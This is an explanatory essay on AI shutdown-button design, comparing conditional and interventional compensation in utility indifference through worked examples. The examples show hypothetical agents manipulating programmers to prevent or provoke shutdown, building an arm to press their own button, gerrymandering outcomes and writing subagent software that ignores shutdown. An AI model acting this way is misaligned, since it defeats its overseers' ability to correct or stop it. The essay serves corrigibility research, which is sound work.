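# Conditioning versus intervention in the design of safe agents

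## What it means to condition and to intervene

Designers of safe AI agents sometimes write a hypothetical question into an agent's goal. One proposal gives an agent whose shutdown button is pressed the reward it would have received if nobody had pressed it, so that it loses nothing by the press. Another scores a question-answering system on what would happen if nobody read its answer, so that it has no incentive to sway its readers. Both proposals need a way to compute what would happen, and there are two standard methods. *Conditioning* considers only the cases in which the hypothetical event occurs. *Intervening* supposes that something from outside forces the event to occur, and leaves the event's usual causes as they were. The two methods often give the same number, but when they differ, the choice between them can determine whether the agent has a reason to manipulate people.

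### Agents, policies and causal graphs

The agents in these proposals maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent will do, perhaps with some randomness, in every situation it might observe. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. This idealisation is useful for checking a design because a perfect maximiser will exploit any loophole in the formula.

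The "if" in that definition is ambiguous, and a causal graph makes the ambiguity visible. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Each variable also has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a background term, which represents whatever the graph leaves out. All the uncertainty comes from the background terms.

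### A barometer and a storm

Low air pressure brings storms and moves the needle of a barometer, but the needle has no effect on the weather. The graph therefore has one arrow from the pressure to the needle and another from the pressure to the storm. For simplicity, suppose that a storm comes on exactly the days when the pressure is low, that this happens on 20% of days, and that the needle is right 90% of the time.

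In 1,000 days there are 200 storms, and the needle points to "low" on 180 of those days. It also points to "low", wrongly, on 80 of the 800 fine days. That makes 260 low readings, 180 of them on stormy days. The conditional probability P(Y | X) is the probability that X and Y both happen divided by the probability of X, so

P(storm | low reading) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose that someone pushes the needle to "low" with a finger every morning. To represent this, one deletes the needle's equation and writes "needle = low" in its place, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes as breaking the arrows that point into the variable. The other equations stay as they were. The finger does nothing to the pressure, storms still come on 200 days in 1,000, and

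P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.2.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, the philosopher Fusco describes the contrast as one between learning that something is so and bringing it about, and her example shows that the two can even have opposite implications. Learning that I own a Rolex is evidence that I am rich, but bringing it about that I own one makes me poorer by the price of the watch.

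A *counterfactual* differs from both conditioning and intervention because it concerns a particular case about which something is already known. Suppose the needle pointed to "low" this morning. Would there have been a storm today if it had pointed to "high"? To answer, one infers the background facts from the observation, changes the one variable, and recomputes. The low reading makes it 69% likely that the pressure is low, and moving the needle to "high" doesn't change the pressure. The probability of a storm is therefore still 0.69, which is the third probability obtained for the same supposition, a high reading.

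| Method | What one supposes | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Keep only the days on which the needle points to "high" | 0.03 |
| Intervention | Someone pushes the needle to "high" every day | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual | The needle pointed to "low" today, but someone had pushed it to "high" | 0.69 |

Counterfactuals also require more knowledge than the other two. The encyclopedia's example is a man who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer, where the risk of cancer is 11% with exposure and 6% without. Even assuming that exposure is unrelated to a person's other risks, the probability that he would have escaped the disease without the exposure could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1. Narrowing that range requires the equations themselves, so a design that relies on a counterfactual needs them too.

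### When the two agree, and how an agent can pull them apart

Conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same probability for Y when X and Y are linked only by X's effect on Y. Randomising X achieves this. If a coin toss sets the needle each morning, the reading carries no information about the pressure, and P(storm | low reading) drops to 0.2. Drug trials assign treatment at random for the same reason. Without randomisation, holding the common causes fixed can sometimes make the two probabilities agree. Among days with the same air pressure, for example, the reading gives no further information about storms.

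An agent's free choice of X is not as good as a coin toss, because the agent can base the choice on something that also affects the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers an experimenter who freely sets a barometer's dial, but only after checking the atmospheric pressure and choosing a reading to match. The dial is then correlated with storms again, though it still doesn't cause them.

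An agent with something to gain can do this on purpose. Suppose that it can see the sky and move the needle, and that its score is the share of low-reading days that are fine. If it leaves the barometer alone, it scores 80/260, or about 0.31. If it pushes the needle to "low" on fine days and to "high" on stormy ones, it scores 1, although there are as many storms as before. If the designers had used P(fine | do(low reading)) as the score, it would be 0.8 whatever the agent did with the needle, and the agent would have no reason to move the needle. The agent can manipulate the conditional probability because its own policy is one of the causes of the reading.

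### Managing the news

Philosophers met the same ambiguity when they asked how a rational person should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes their standard test case, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take an opaque box, or that box together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by what it indicates, using P(outcome | act). At 95% confidence in the predictor, the figure used in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the opaque box alone is worth $950,000 and both boxes together $51,000. *Causal decision theory* rates an act by what it brings about, using P(outcome | do(act)). Your choice cannot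 change what is already in the box, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, however likely the opaque box is to contain the million. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, complained that the evidential rule "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". Its defenders answer that people who take only the opaque box end up richer, and philosophers still disagree after more than fifty years.

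The phrase "managing the news" is useful whichever side is right. An agent manages the news when it acts to produce evidence of good outcomes without making those outcomes more likely. It need not be an evidential decision theorist to do this. The agent with the barometer causes its score to rise by pushing the needle, and a strict causal decision theorist in its position would do the same, because the conditioning is in the score that the designers wrote. In Newcomb's problem, the conditioning is in how the agent chooses, so fixing one problem does not by itself fix the other.

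### Unriggable and uninfluenceable events

One response is to condition only on events that the agent cannot affect, but "cannot affect" needs a definition. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later earns reward by selling drinks to people who wear them. The robot gives everybody a wristband. Wearing a wristband is a *riggable* event, since its probability depends on what the robot decides to do. An event X is *unriggable* if its expected probability is the same under every policy, from any point in the agent's history. With h for the history so far and π and π′ for any two policies, the condition is

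P(X | h, π) = P(X | h, π′).

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a stronger property, *uninfluenceable*, for the process by which an agent learns what to value. Applied to an event X, it requires that the probability of X depend only on facts the agent cannot affect. Write μ for a full description of those facts. Then there must be a fixed probability P(X | μ) for each μ, and the agent's estimate of X must always equal the sum, over every μ, of P(X | μ) × P(μ | h). The agent's actions can change this estimate only by revealing more about μ. Every uninfluenceable event is unriggable, because the agent can choose which facts to investigate but cannot expect the findings to move its estimate in a particular direction.

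The converse fails. Suppose that a household robot is waiting for its owner to tell it whether to cook or tidy, and that it considers the two equally likely. Instead of waiting, it tosses a coin and treats the result as its instruction. It might well prefer this, since it can then start work at once. The probability that the task will be cooking is 0.5 whether it waits or tosses, so by the definition it has not rigged the choice. Yet the owner no longer has any say. An instruction to cook from the owner means that the owner wants a meal, whereas a coin toss that selects cooking matches the owner's wishes only half the time. The toss has removed the correlation between the instruction and the owner's wishes, which was what made the instruction useful.

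*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, an informal companion to the 2020 paper, points out that cases like this are fragile. Suppose the robot sees its owner put a pan on the stove, so that cooking becomes 90% likely if the robot waits. The coin still gives 50%, so the policy now changes the probability. Strictly, the definition covers every history, so the possibility of such an observation is enough to violate it. The event is unriggable only if the robot's beliefs happen to balance, and almost any new information upsets that balance. An uninfluenceable event doesn't have this weakness, because new information about μ shifts the estimate equally under every policy.

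### Causal influence diagrams

In problems more complex than the barometer example, a *causal influence diagram* can help spot trouble before any calculation. It is a causal graph in which some nodes are the agent's decisions and others its utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. A decision has no equation until the agent supplies one, which is its policy.

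Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*: the agent has a reason to influence a variable X because doing so is a means to utility. Their definition rests on a nested counterfactual. Let X take the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else follows the decision that the agent actually made. If this changes expected utility, and does so for every optimal policy, the incentive is present. (It isolates the part of a decision's effect that runs through X, a simple case of what the literature calls a path-specific effect.)

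For a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, so the test needs no numbers. Take a system that chooses posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by shaping the user's opinions. Because of this second path, the system may have a reason to change those opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to get. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later formal account of intention in agents, arrives at the same graphical criteria.

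A path shows only that an incentive is possible, since some numbers compatible with the diagram produce one and others may not. Without a path, no compatible numbers can produce an incentive. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it doesn't cover side effects, so the redesigned system might still change people's opinions by accident. It also depends on drawing the arrows correctly, which is easier for the parts that the designers build than for the people who use the system.

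When applied to the barometer, the test flags the needle, which lies on a path from the agent's decision to its score, and clears the weather, which the agent cannot affect. Scoring by P(fine | do(low reading)) breaks that path by removing the arrow from needle to score. The test is not sufficient for Newcomb's problem, where no arrow leads from your choice to the contents of the opaque box. The diagram therefore contains no incentive to control them, but an evidential decision theorist will still choose as though there were one. A check on any of these designs therefore has to cover correlations as well as causes, by determining which event the design supposes and whether the agent can affect that event or anything correlated with it.

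## A shutdown button with compensation computed by conditioning

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. With *utility indifference*, designers try to remove that reason through compensation, adjusting the agent's utility so that it expects the same amount whether or not it is shut down. To set the compensation, they need to know how much utility the agent would get if it kept running. A much-studied version of the design from 2015 uses a conditional expectation for this quantity, which the agent can raise without making anything go better.

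### From a detonator to a button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined people who don't fully understand an AI's motives and keep a finger on a detonator in case it turns against them. The detonator alone gives little protection, since a capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or of the person holding the detonator. If the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, those extra steps would only give its plan more ways to fail, so it would probably skip them.

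Armstrong's method requires no understanding of the AI's utility function, u. The designers pick a chance event with two outcomes, 0 and 1, and connect the explosives so that outcome 1 almost certainly sets them off. Take everything that has happened up to the chance event, and let U0 and U1 be the average utility of the possible continuations with outcome 0 and with outcome 1. The designers then replace u with a new function v:

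v = u after outcome 0

v = u − U1 + U0 after outcome 1

The average of v after outcome 1 is U1 − U1 + U0 = U0, the same as after outcome 0, so the agent's earlier decisions don't depend on how likely the explosion is. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement as the chance event, or a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly so that its probability would stay constant and partly because U0 would become zero divided by zero if the agent worked out that outcome 0 could not happen.

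*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) applied the same kind of compensation to a shutdown button pressed by people. An agent can influence whether the button is pressed far more easily than it can influence a quantum measurement, because it can persuade the people or press the button itself.

### The model and its five requirements

The 2015 model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, which shows whether they pressed and may show other things too. Finally the agent takes a second action, a2. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt to state their goals, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. (Writing U_S is itself hard. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping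 every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the work apart safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.) The task is to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
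4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues did not find a function that meets all five requirements. Later papers still use the list to evaluate new methods. For example, the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is meant to satisfy all of them except the one about subagents, for which it needs an extension.

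Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops one requirement from the list, that the agent not cause the button to be pressed, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Thorstad also doubts that agents would resist shutdown as readily as the model implies. An agent that cares about people's wishes would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on may end very badly, and many such agents would then prefer to stop. An example from Soares and colleagues counts against relying on this. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. How much weight each argument deserves depends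 on how badly the goal might go wrong. A shutdown button matters most when the agent has misunderstood what people want, which is also when its respect for their wishes is least dependable.

Soares and colleagues rejected using penalties for interfering with the button instead of compensation, because a penalty leaves the original incentive in place. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers, and loses points for "deception", has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception omits. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent that had no incentive to mislead its programmers to begin with.

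### Why a fixed payoff fails

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to pay a fixed amount, c, for shutting down after a press. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can talk them out of it, which costs 1 unit of U_N and lowers the probability to 0.1. The two options are then worth:

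leave the programmers alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c

talk them out of it: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c

Talking them out of it is better whenever c is below 7.75. Now suppose that, for the same loss of utility, the agent could instead provoke them and raise the probability of a press to 0.9. Provoking them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c, which is better than leaving them alone whenever c is above 10.25. The agent therefore leaves them alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks as the loss from manipulation gets smaller. If the loss from either kind of manipulation is 0.1 instead of 1, c must be between 9.775 and 10.025.

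Soares and colleagues prove that, for any such manipulative action, a low enough payoff makes the agent prevent the button press and a high enough payoff makes it seek one. They considered the high payoff potentially very dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it.

In this example the designers could set c to exactly 10, but that number would soon be wrong. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than 10 and the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown. If its prospects become much worse, it has a reason to cause shutdown. The compensation has to change with what the agent expects from normal operation.

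### Compensation that follows the agent's prospects

Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction term, f, that depends on the agent's first action:

U = U_N if nobody presses

U = U_S + f(a1) if someone presses

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

E is an expected value, the bar marks conditioning, and the semicolon marks the action that the agent has taken. The first part of f compensates the agent for the normal operation it loses, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S, so high values of U_S give it no reason to cause a press. Since f doesn't depend on the second action, it doesn't affect the agent's choice of that action. After a press, the agent picks the action that scores highest under U_S, which is to shut down.

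To see how the agent chooses its first action, split its expected utility into the two cases:

E[U; a1] = P(no press; a1) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + P(press; a1) × E[U_S + f(a1) | press; a1]

Once the agent has chosen a1, f(a1) is a fixed number, so the last expectation is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). Writing out f gives

E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1].

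The U_S terms have cancelled, and the agent now expects the same amount in both cases. As the two probabilities add up to 1, the whole expression reduces to

E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1].

The agent's expected utility no longer contains the probability of a press. In the earlier example, talking the programmers out of a press is now worth 9 and leaving them alone is worth 10, however likely they are to press. Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press it.

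The formula for f computes the average of U_N over the cases in which nobody presses the button. People often describe the design informally as giving the agent what it would have got if nobody had pressed, but that is a different quantity. The cases without a press may be luckier or unluckier than the one in which the press occurred, and the agent's first action can determine in which cases nobody presses.

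### A coin and a mechanical arm

Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and that the programmers do not intend to press the button. The agent can either just watch the toss or build a tiny arm that will press the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, the absence of a press carries no information about the coin:

E[U_N | no press; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

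If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads:

E[U_N | no press; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. Its utility in each case is as follows:

| First action | Coin | Button | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Heads | No press | 10 |
| Watch | Tails | No press | 0 |
| Build the arm | Heads | No press | 10 |
| Build the arm | Tails | Press | U_S + (10 − U_S) = 10 |

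On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. Without the press, the agent would have earned nothing on that toss, but its compensation is 10 because the button now goes unpressed only on heads. The coin still lands heads only half the time, so the arm improves nothing as measured by U_N, and it leaves the agent shut down after every tails.

Soares and colleagues likened this behaviour to evidential decision theory and borrowed Lewis's phrase about managing the news. But as with the barometer, a causal decision theorist would build the arm too, because building it causes U to average 10 instead of 5.

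The example is consistent with the earlier result that the agent will sacrifice no utility to change the probability of a press, because that result concerns actions that lower E[U_N | no press], and the arm raises it. The agent also has an instrumental control incentive on the button, under the standard definition. Suppose the agent builds the arm, but the button takes the state it would have had if the agent had only watched, so that it stays up on tails. Expected utility then falls from 10 to 5, so the agent has a reason to influence the button. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) credits indifference methods in general with removing this incentive, but the example shows that the conditional version does not always remove it.

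The same trick works with much longer odds. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 unit of U_N and has a one-in-ten-million chance of paying 1,000,000, so buying it loses 0.9 on average. If the agent also builds an arm that presses the button unless the ticket wins, then E[U_N | no press] is 999,999, and the agent will prefer this plan to almost anything else it could do. It would take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown after all but the best results.

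Good news creates the opposite incentive. If someone has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, then only tails occurs without a press, E[U_N | no press] is 0, and the agent gains by removing the arm. People can play the part of that arm. Suppose that the programmers dislike what the agent does after heads and press the button 90% of the time when they see it, but never after tails. Heads without a press then has probability 0.05 and tails without a press 0.5, so

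E[U_N | no press] = (0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) / 0.55 ≈ 0.91.

The agent can raise this to 5 by changing the programmers' minds so that they no longer react to heads. This incentive is perhaps the most worrying one in the model, because the programmers don't trust U_N, and an outcome that U_N rates very highly may be the kind that makes them press the button.

An agent with no arm and no access to the button can still get it pressed by behaving badly. It commits itself in advance to doing something destructive if the coin lands tails, and leaves the rest to the programmers. If they always respond by pressing the button, the destruction costs the agent nothing, because the damage occurs only in cases that E[U_N | no press] leaves out. The plan can pay off even with less reliable programmers. Suppose that they fail to react one time in five, and that U_N is −5 when the agent has done the damage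 and nobody presses. Then

E[U_N | no press] = (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5)) / 0.6 = 7.5,

which is still better than the 5 it gets by watching.

### Fixed weights do not help

One might suspect that the trouble lies in how much each case counts. The agent ignores everything that happens after a press, so perhaps the designers should make it care about both cases, in proportions that it cannot alter. They would choose a fixed weight q, say one half, and have the agent maximise

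q × E[U_N | no press] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | press].

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, devised an example in which this fails. An agent makes paperclips by default, and a button switches its goal to staples. The agent first receives 1 to 10 resources, with each number equally likely. It may then press the button, after which it makes one paperclip or staple per resource, depending on its goal. Its score is half the average number of paperclips when the button is not pressed, plus half the average number of staples when it is.

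If the agent presses at random, it has 5.5 resources on average in both groups of cases, and its score is 5.5. Suppose instead that it presses only when it has received 10 resources. Every case with a press now yields 10 staples. The cases without a press yield between 1 and 9 paperclips, or 5 on average, so the score is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5.

No deterministic policy does better. Yet the agent makes 5.5 objects on average, as it would under any policy that uses all its resources. It receives 10 resources only a tenth of the time, but those cases now account for half of its score.

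Taylor called this gerrymandering. The weights fix how much each group of cases counts, but the agent decides which cases go into which group, much as a party that cannot change how many seats each district has can still redraw the boundaries. Unriggable events have the same weakness, which is why the household robot could replace its owner's instruction with a coin toss. The only remedy Taylor knew of was to intervene on the button instead of using conditional values.

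### Subagents that ignore the button

Compensation can also go wrong when the agent isn't managing the news. Suppose the agent runs a building site and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It can write careful software, which brings the machines to a safe halt when someone presses the button, or quick software, which ignores the button and saves a little work. Say U_N is 99.99 with the careful software and 100 with the quick software. After a press, U_S is 0 if all the machines halt and −1,000,000 if they keep going.

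| | Careful software | Quick software |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 99.99 | 100 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Compensation, f | 99.99 | 1,000,100 |
| U after a press | 99.99 | 100 |

The agent writes the quick software. U_S contains a heavy penalty for runaway machines, but f cancels all of it by subtracting whatever the agent expects to get from U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses this way no matter how small the saving or how large the penalty. The result also applies to the agent's own code, so it would not accept the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites itself. Armstrong had already warned in 2010 that a self-improving agent might undermine its own indifference.

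Conditioning does not cause this failure. If a coin toss determined whether the button was pressed, the press would be unrelated to anything the agent did, so conditioning and intervening would give the same result, and every number in the table would stay the same.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a cruder scheme with the same weakness. The agent's reward for shutting down equals whatever it expects to receive once it reaches the state in which the button takes effect. Such an agent accepts shutdown if it would get slightly less reward by avoiding the button. But it would have a reason to take the button apart if it could get slightly more reward by using the parts for something else.

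The conflict is partly in the requirements themselves. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button will not devote any resources to subagents that obey the button, because a U_N maximiser that expects no press would not. The agent must therefore devote some resources to this, but Soares and colleagues could not say how much. Without a limit, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

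Carey and Everitt identify the conditions under which utility indifference is enough. Every first action that maximises E[U_N | no press] must leave people willing to request shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation. It must also leave the agent able to shut down completely, including its subagents. Both instructions must have some chance of occurring under every policy, and shutting down must never be harmful in itself. The formula for f does not guarantee that people will be vigilant or that subagents will obey, so the designers would have to ensure both another way.

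Soares and colleagues proposed a possible repair for only the coin and the arm. They thought that replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news, and they left the details to future work. The subagent problem looked harder to them, because the compensation that offsets the loss from a runaway machine is part of what makes the agent indifferent to the button.

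## A shutdown button with compensation computed by intervention

An online discussion of the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues later produced a formula that intervenes on the button instead of conditioning on it:

U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press); a1] if nobody presses

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press); a1] if someone presses

The agent's total utility is the sum of two terms. One utility function is applied to what actually happens, and the other to a hypothetical in which an outside intervention sets the button to the opposite state. After the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change the hypothetical term, so it maximises the shutdown utility, U_S, and shuts down.

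The formula also seems to solve the problem with the building site software. Careful software is now worth 99.99 + 0 and quick software 100 − 1,000,000, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent writes the careful version. But the scale of the two utilities now matters, and if the quick software gained two million units of U_N, the agent would write that instead. One participant worried about an agent that decides it must take over the world to save it, and builds an army of subagents without putting any effort into making them obey the button. They suggested that a well-designed U_S would penalise large failures more than small ones. That may be right, but U_S is already hard to write, and this requirement would make it harder.

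### The coin under four rules

In the coin example, U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and the arm presses the button on tails. Suppose shutting down is worth s however the coin lands. There are at least four ways to value the two actions.

*Conditional compensation* is the 2015 formula, which gives 5 for watching and 10 for the arm.

*Intervention in the compensation alone* keeps that formula but changes the correction term to

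f(a1) = E[U_N | do(no press); a1] − E[U_S | do(press); a1].

If something holds the button up from outside, the arm can't press it and the coin still lands heads half the time, so the correction is 5 − s. Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm, heads gives 10 and tails gives s + (5 − s) = 5, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. The formula from the online discussion also favors the arm by 2.5 if its expectations use the agent's beliefs from before it observes anything, as one of its proposers specified. The arm is then worth 7.5 + s and watching is worth 5 + s.

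*Intervened worlds only* drops the real cases from the agent's score altogether. With a fixed weight q, the agent maximises

q × E[U_N | do(no press); a1] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press); a1].

Both actions are worth 5q + (1 − q)s, which is close to 5 when q is close to 1.

*Compensation at the press* gives the agent, when someone or something presses the button, what it would have earned by continuing from the state of the world at that moment. The arm presses only if the coin has landed tails, in which case continuing would have earned nothing. The arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

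| Rule | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional compensation | 5 | 10 |
| Intervention in the compensation alone | 5 | 7.5 |
| Intervened worlds only (q near 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Compensation at the press | 5 | 5 |

So replacing the conditioning bar with do() isn't enough. Intervention corrects the average from 10 to 5, but the agent receives that average only after tails, when it would otherwise have earned 0. To remove the gain, the compensation must depend on this particular coin having landed tails, which makes it a counterfactual. The same distinction gave 0.20 and 0.69 for the barometer. If nobody has seen the coin, we must first infer tails from the press, since the arm presses only on tails. Scoring only intervened worlds also avoids the problem, because it gives no compensation for real presses.

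Under the last two rules, the agent is indifferent between building the arm and watching, so it would sacrifice no U_N to build the arm, but it would still build one as a by-product of something useful. It would sacrifice up to 5 units of U_N under conditional compensation, and up to 2.5 with intervention in the compensation alone.

### What exactly to intervene on

A participant in the same discussion found a way to swindle an agent that uses the do() formula. Suppose everyone knows that the programmers will press the button. A stranger asks the agent for 1 unit of U_N and promises 2 in return if there is no press. The agent accepts because it gains 2 − 1 = 1 in the hypothetical world with no press, even though it will actually lose 1.

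The designers could intervene on the electronic signal that reaches the agent rather than on the physical button. In the hypothetical, the programmers still push the button, but the signal is missing. The agent then declines to pay if the stranger's promise depends on the push, and pays again if it depends on the signal. A complete repair would have to stop the signal from affecting anything else in the agent's model of the world, which the proposer thought would be difficult to set up and "horribly hacky".

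### Taylor's three-sided die

Jessica Taylor, who devised the gerrymandering example, showed how to score intervened worlds only without any special operator. An invisible die has three results. With a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism blocks the button. With the same probability, a mechanism forces the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility is

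q × U_N if the mechanism blocks the button

(1 − q) × U_S if the mechanism forces it down

0 otherwise.

The agent's expected utility is ε times the weighted sum given above. When the agent sees that the button is up, the only case that counts toward its expected utility is the one where the mechanism blocked the button, so the agent works for U_N. When the button is down, the agent shuts down by the same reasoning. Before it sees the button's position, it gathers resources that would serve either goal and puts off important decisions. It has no reason to touch the button, because in the cases that count, touching it makes no difference, whoever does it.

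Taylor then gave two objections to the design. The first is that the agent makes bad bets, because it values its actions using cases in which the button's position is independent of what people intended. Suppose people intend to press the button half the time. A stranger offers the agent 2 units if the button's position doesn't match their intention, and takes 1 unit if it does. The agent gives a mismatch a probability of one half and values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it accepts. In reality a mismatch almost never happens, and the agent loses 1 unit nearly every time.

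The other objection is that the intervention removes the agent's incentive to interfere with the shutdown button but gives it an incentive to manipulate people. When the button fails, people try something else, such as bombs. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 if people leave the agent alone and 0 if they bomb it, and that they will bomb it whenever they press and nothing happens. If people want to press half the time, E[U_N | do(no press)] is 5. If the agent can manipulate them into accepting the failure, at a cost of 1, this rises to 9. An agent that has to do this in advance will do it in ordinary cases too, because it can't see the die.

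Both problems arise because the agent ignores nearly all of the probability. Taylor doubted that a causal version of indifference could avoid this and was unsure whether any other version could.

The designers might instead intervene earlier in the causal chain, on the people. Suppose a coin flip decides whether people are able to want a shutdown, and the button works for anyone who reaches for it. The agent would then benefit from learning early how the coin landed, and critics of this idea noticed that the easiest test is to frighten somebody. If the person reaches for the button, the agent should prepare to shut down, and if not, it can safely pursue its normal goal.

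### Armstrong's replies

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) starts from the same objection. People who try to change an agent's goal and fail will panic and try again, so their behaviour after a failed attempt is a poor guide to what they would do if they had never tried. Armstrong wanted the agent to compare worlds in which people choose one goal with worlds in which they choose another. His proposal scores each case by the goal that people would have chosen if the agent had taken a default action.

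In his example, people are equally likely to choose goal u or goal v, and the agent holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket wins, the agent can raise the chosen goal to 1. Otherwise, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the agent leaves people alone, it expects 0.1 when they choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose v, or 0.325 on average. It could instead make them choose u exactly when the ticket wins, which would raise its expected value to 1 if compensation is based on E[u | people choose u].

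The trick has a different value under Armstrong's rule. In the cases where people would have chosen u anyway, it still yields 0.1. In the cases where they would have chosen v, a winning ticket now goes to u, so v stays at 0.5. The average is 0.3, so the agent leaves people alone.

The weakness is that the agent acts on the choice people would have made rather than the one they do make. Taylor pointed out that nobody would shut down an agent that did nothing, so if doing nothing is the default, the agent would give shutdown almost no weight. Suppose that patient people tolerate an idle agent and impatient people switch it off. The agent then treats a button press only as evidence about whether the people are patient, and will sometimes ignore it. Armstrong agreed and added that the agent has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism people use to choose.

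In another reply from the same period, Armstrong corrected only the agent's estimate of which goal people will choose, not its beliefs about the world. If an action is expected to move that estimate, the correction moves it back by the same amount. Suppose that two goals each have probability 0.5, and that the agent arranges for people to choose the first goal only if it wins a one-in-a-million lottery. After a win, the agent gives the first goal a weight of 1. After a loss, it still gives the first goal a weight of about 0.4999995, so the average weight remains 0.5.

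This agent makes accurate bets because its beliefs are accurate, and it doesn't care about worlds where the button mysteriously fails. The correction answers both of Taylor's objections but only partly solves the lottery problem. If the prize is worth 1,000,000 to the first goal and nothing to the second, the trick raises the agent's expectation from 0.5 to 1, because the first goal now has full weight in the one case where it matters. This is far less than the 1,000,000 it would expect with conditional compensation, but it is still a gain. The choice of goal is now unriggable but not uninfluenceable. People also lose some control, because after a loss the agent gives almost half its weight to the first goal even though they have chosen the second.

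### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out two kinds of counterfactual in full for their robot at the concert. Half the people who arrive are adults, and a person's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which reduces its reward by 1. A human also checks 1% of people at random, corrects any mistake, and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

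If it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, the fines cost 1/300 on average and half the customers can buy a drink, for a total of 1/2 − 1/300 ≈ 0.497. If it gives everybody a wristband, the fines rise to 1/200, but 199 customers in 200 can buy a drink, for a total of 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99.

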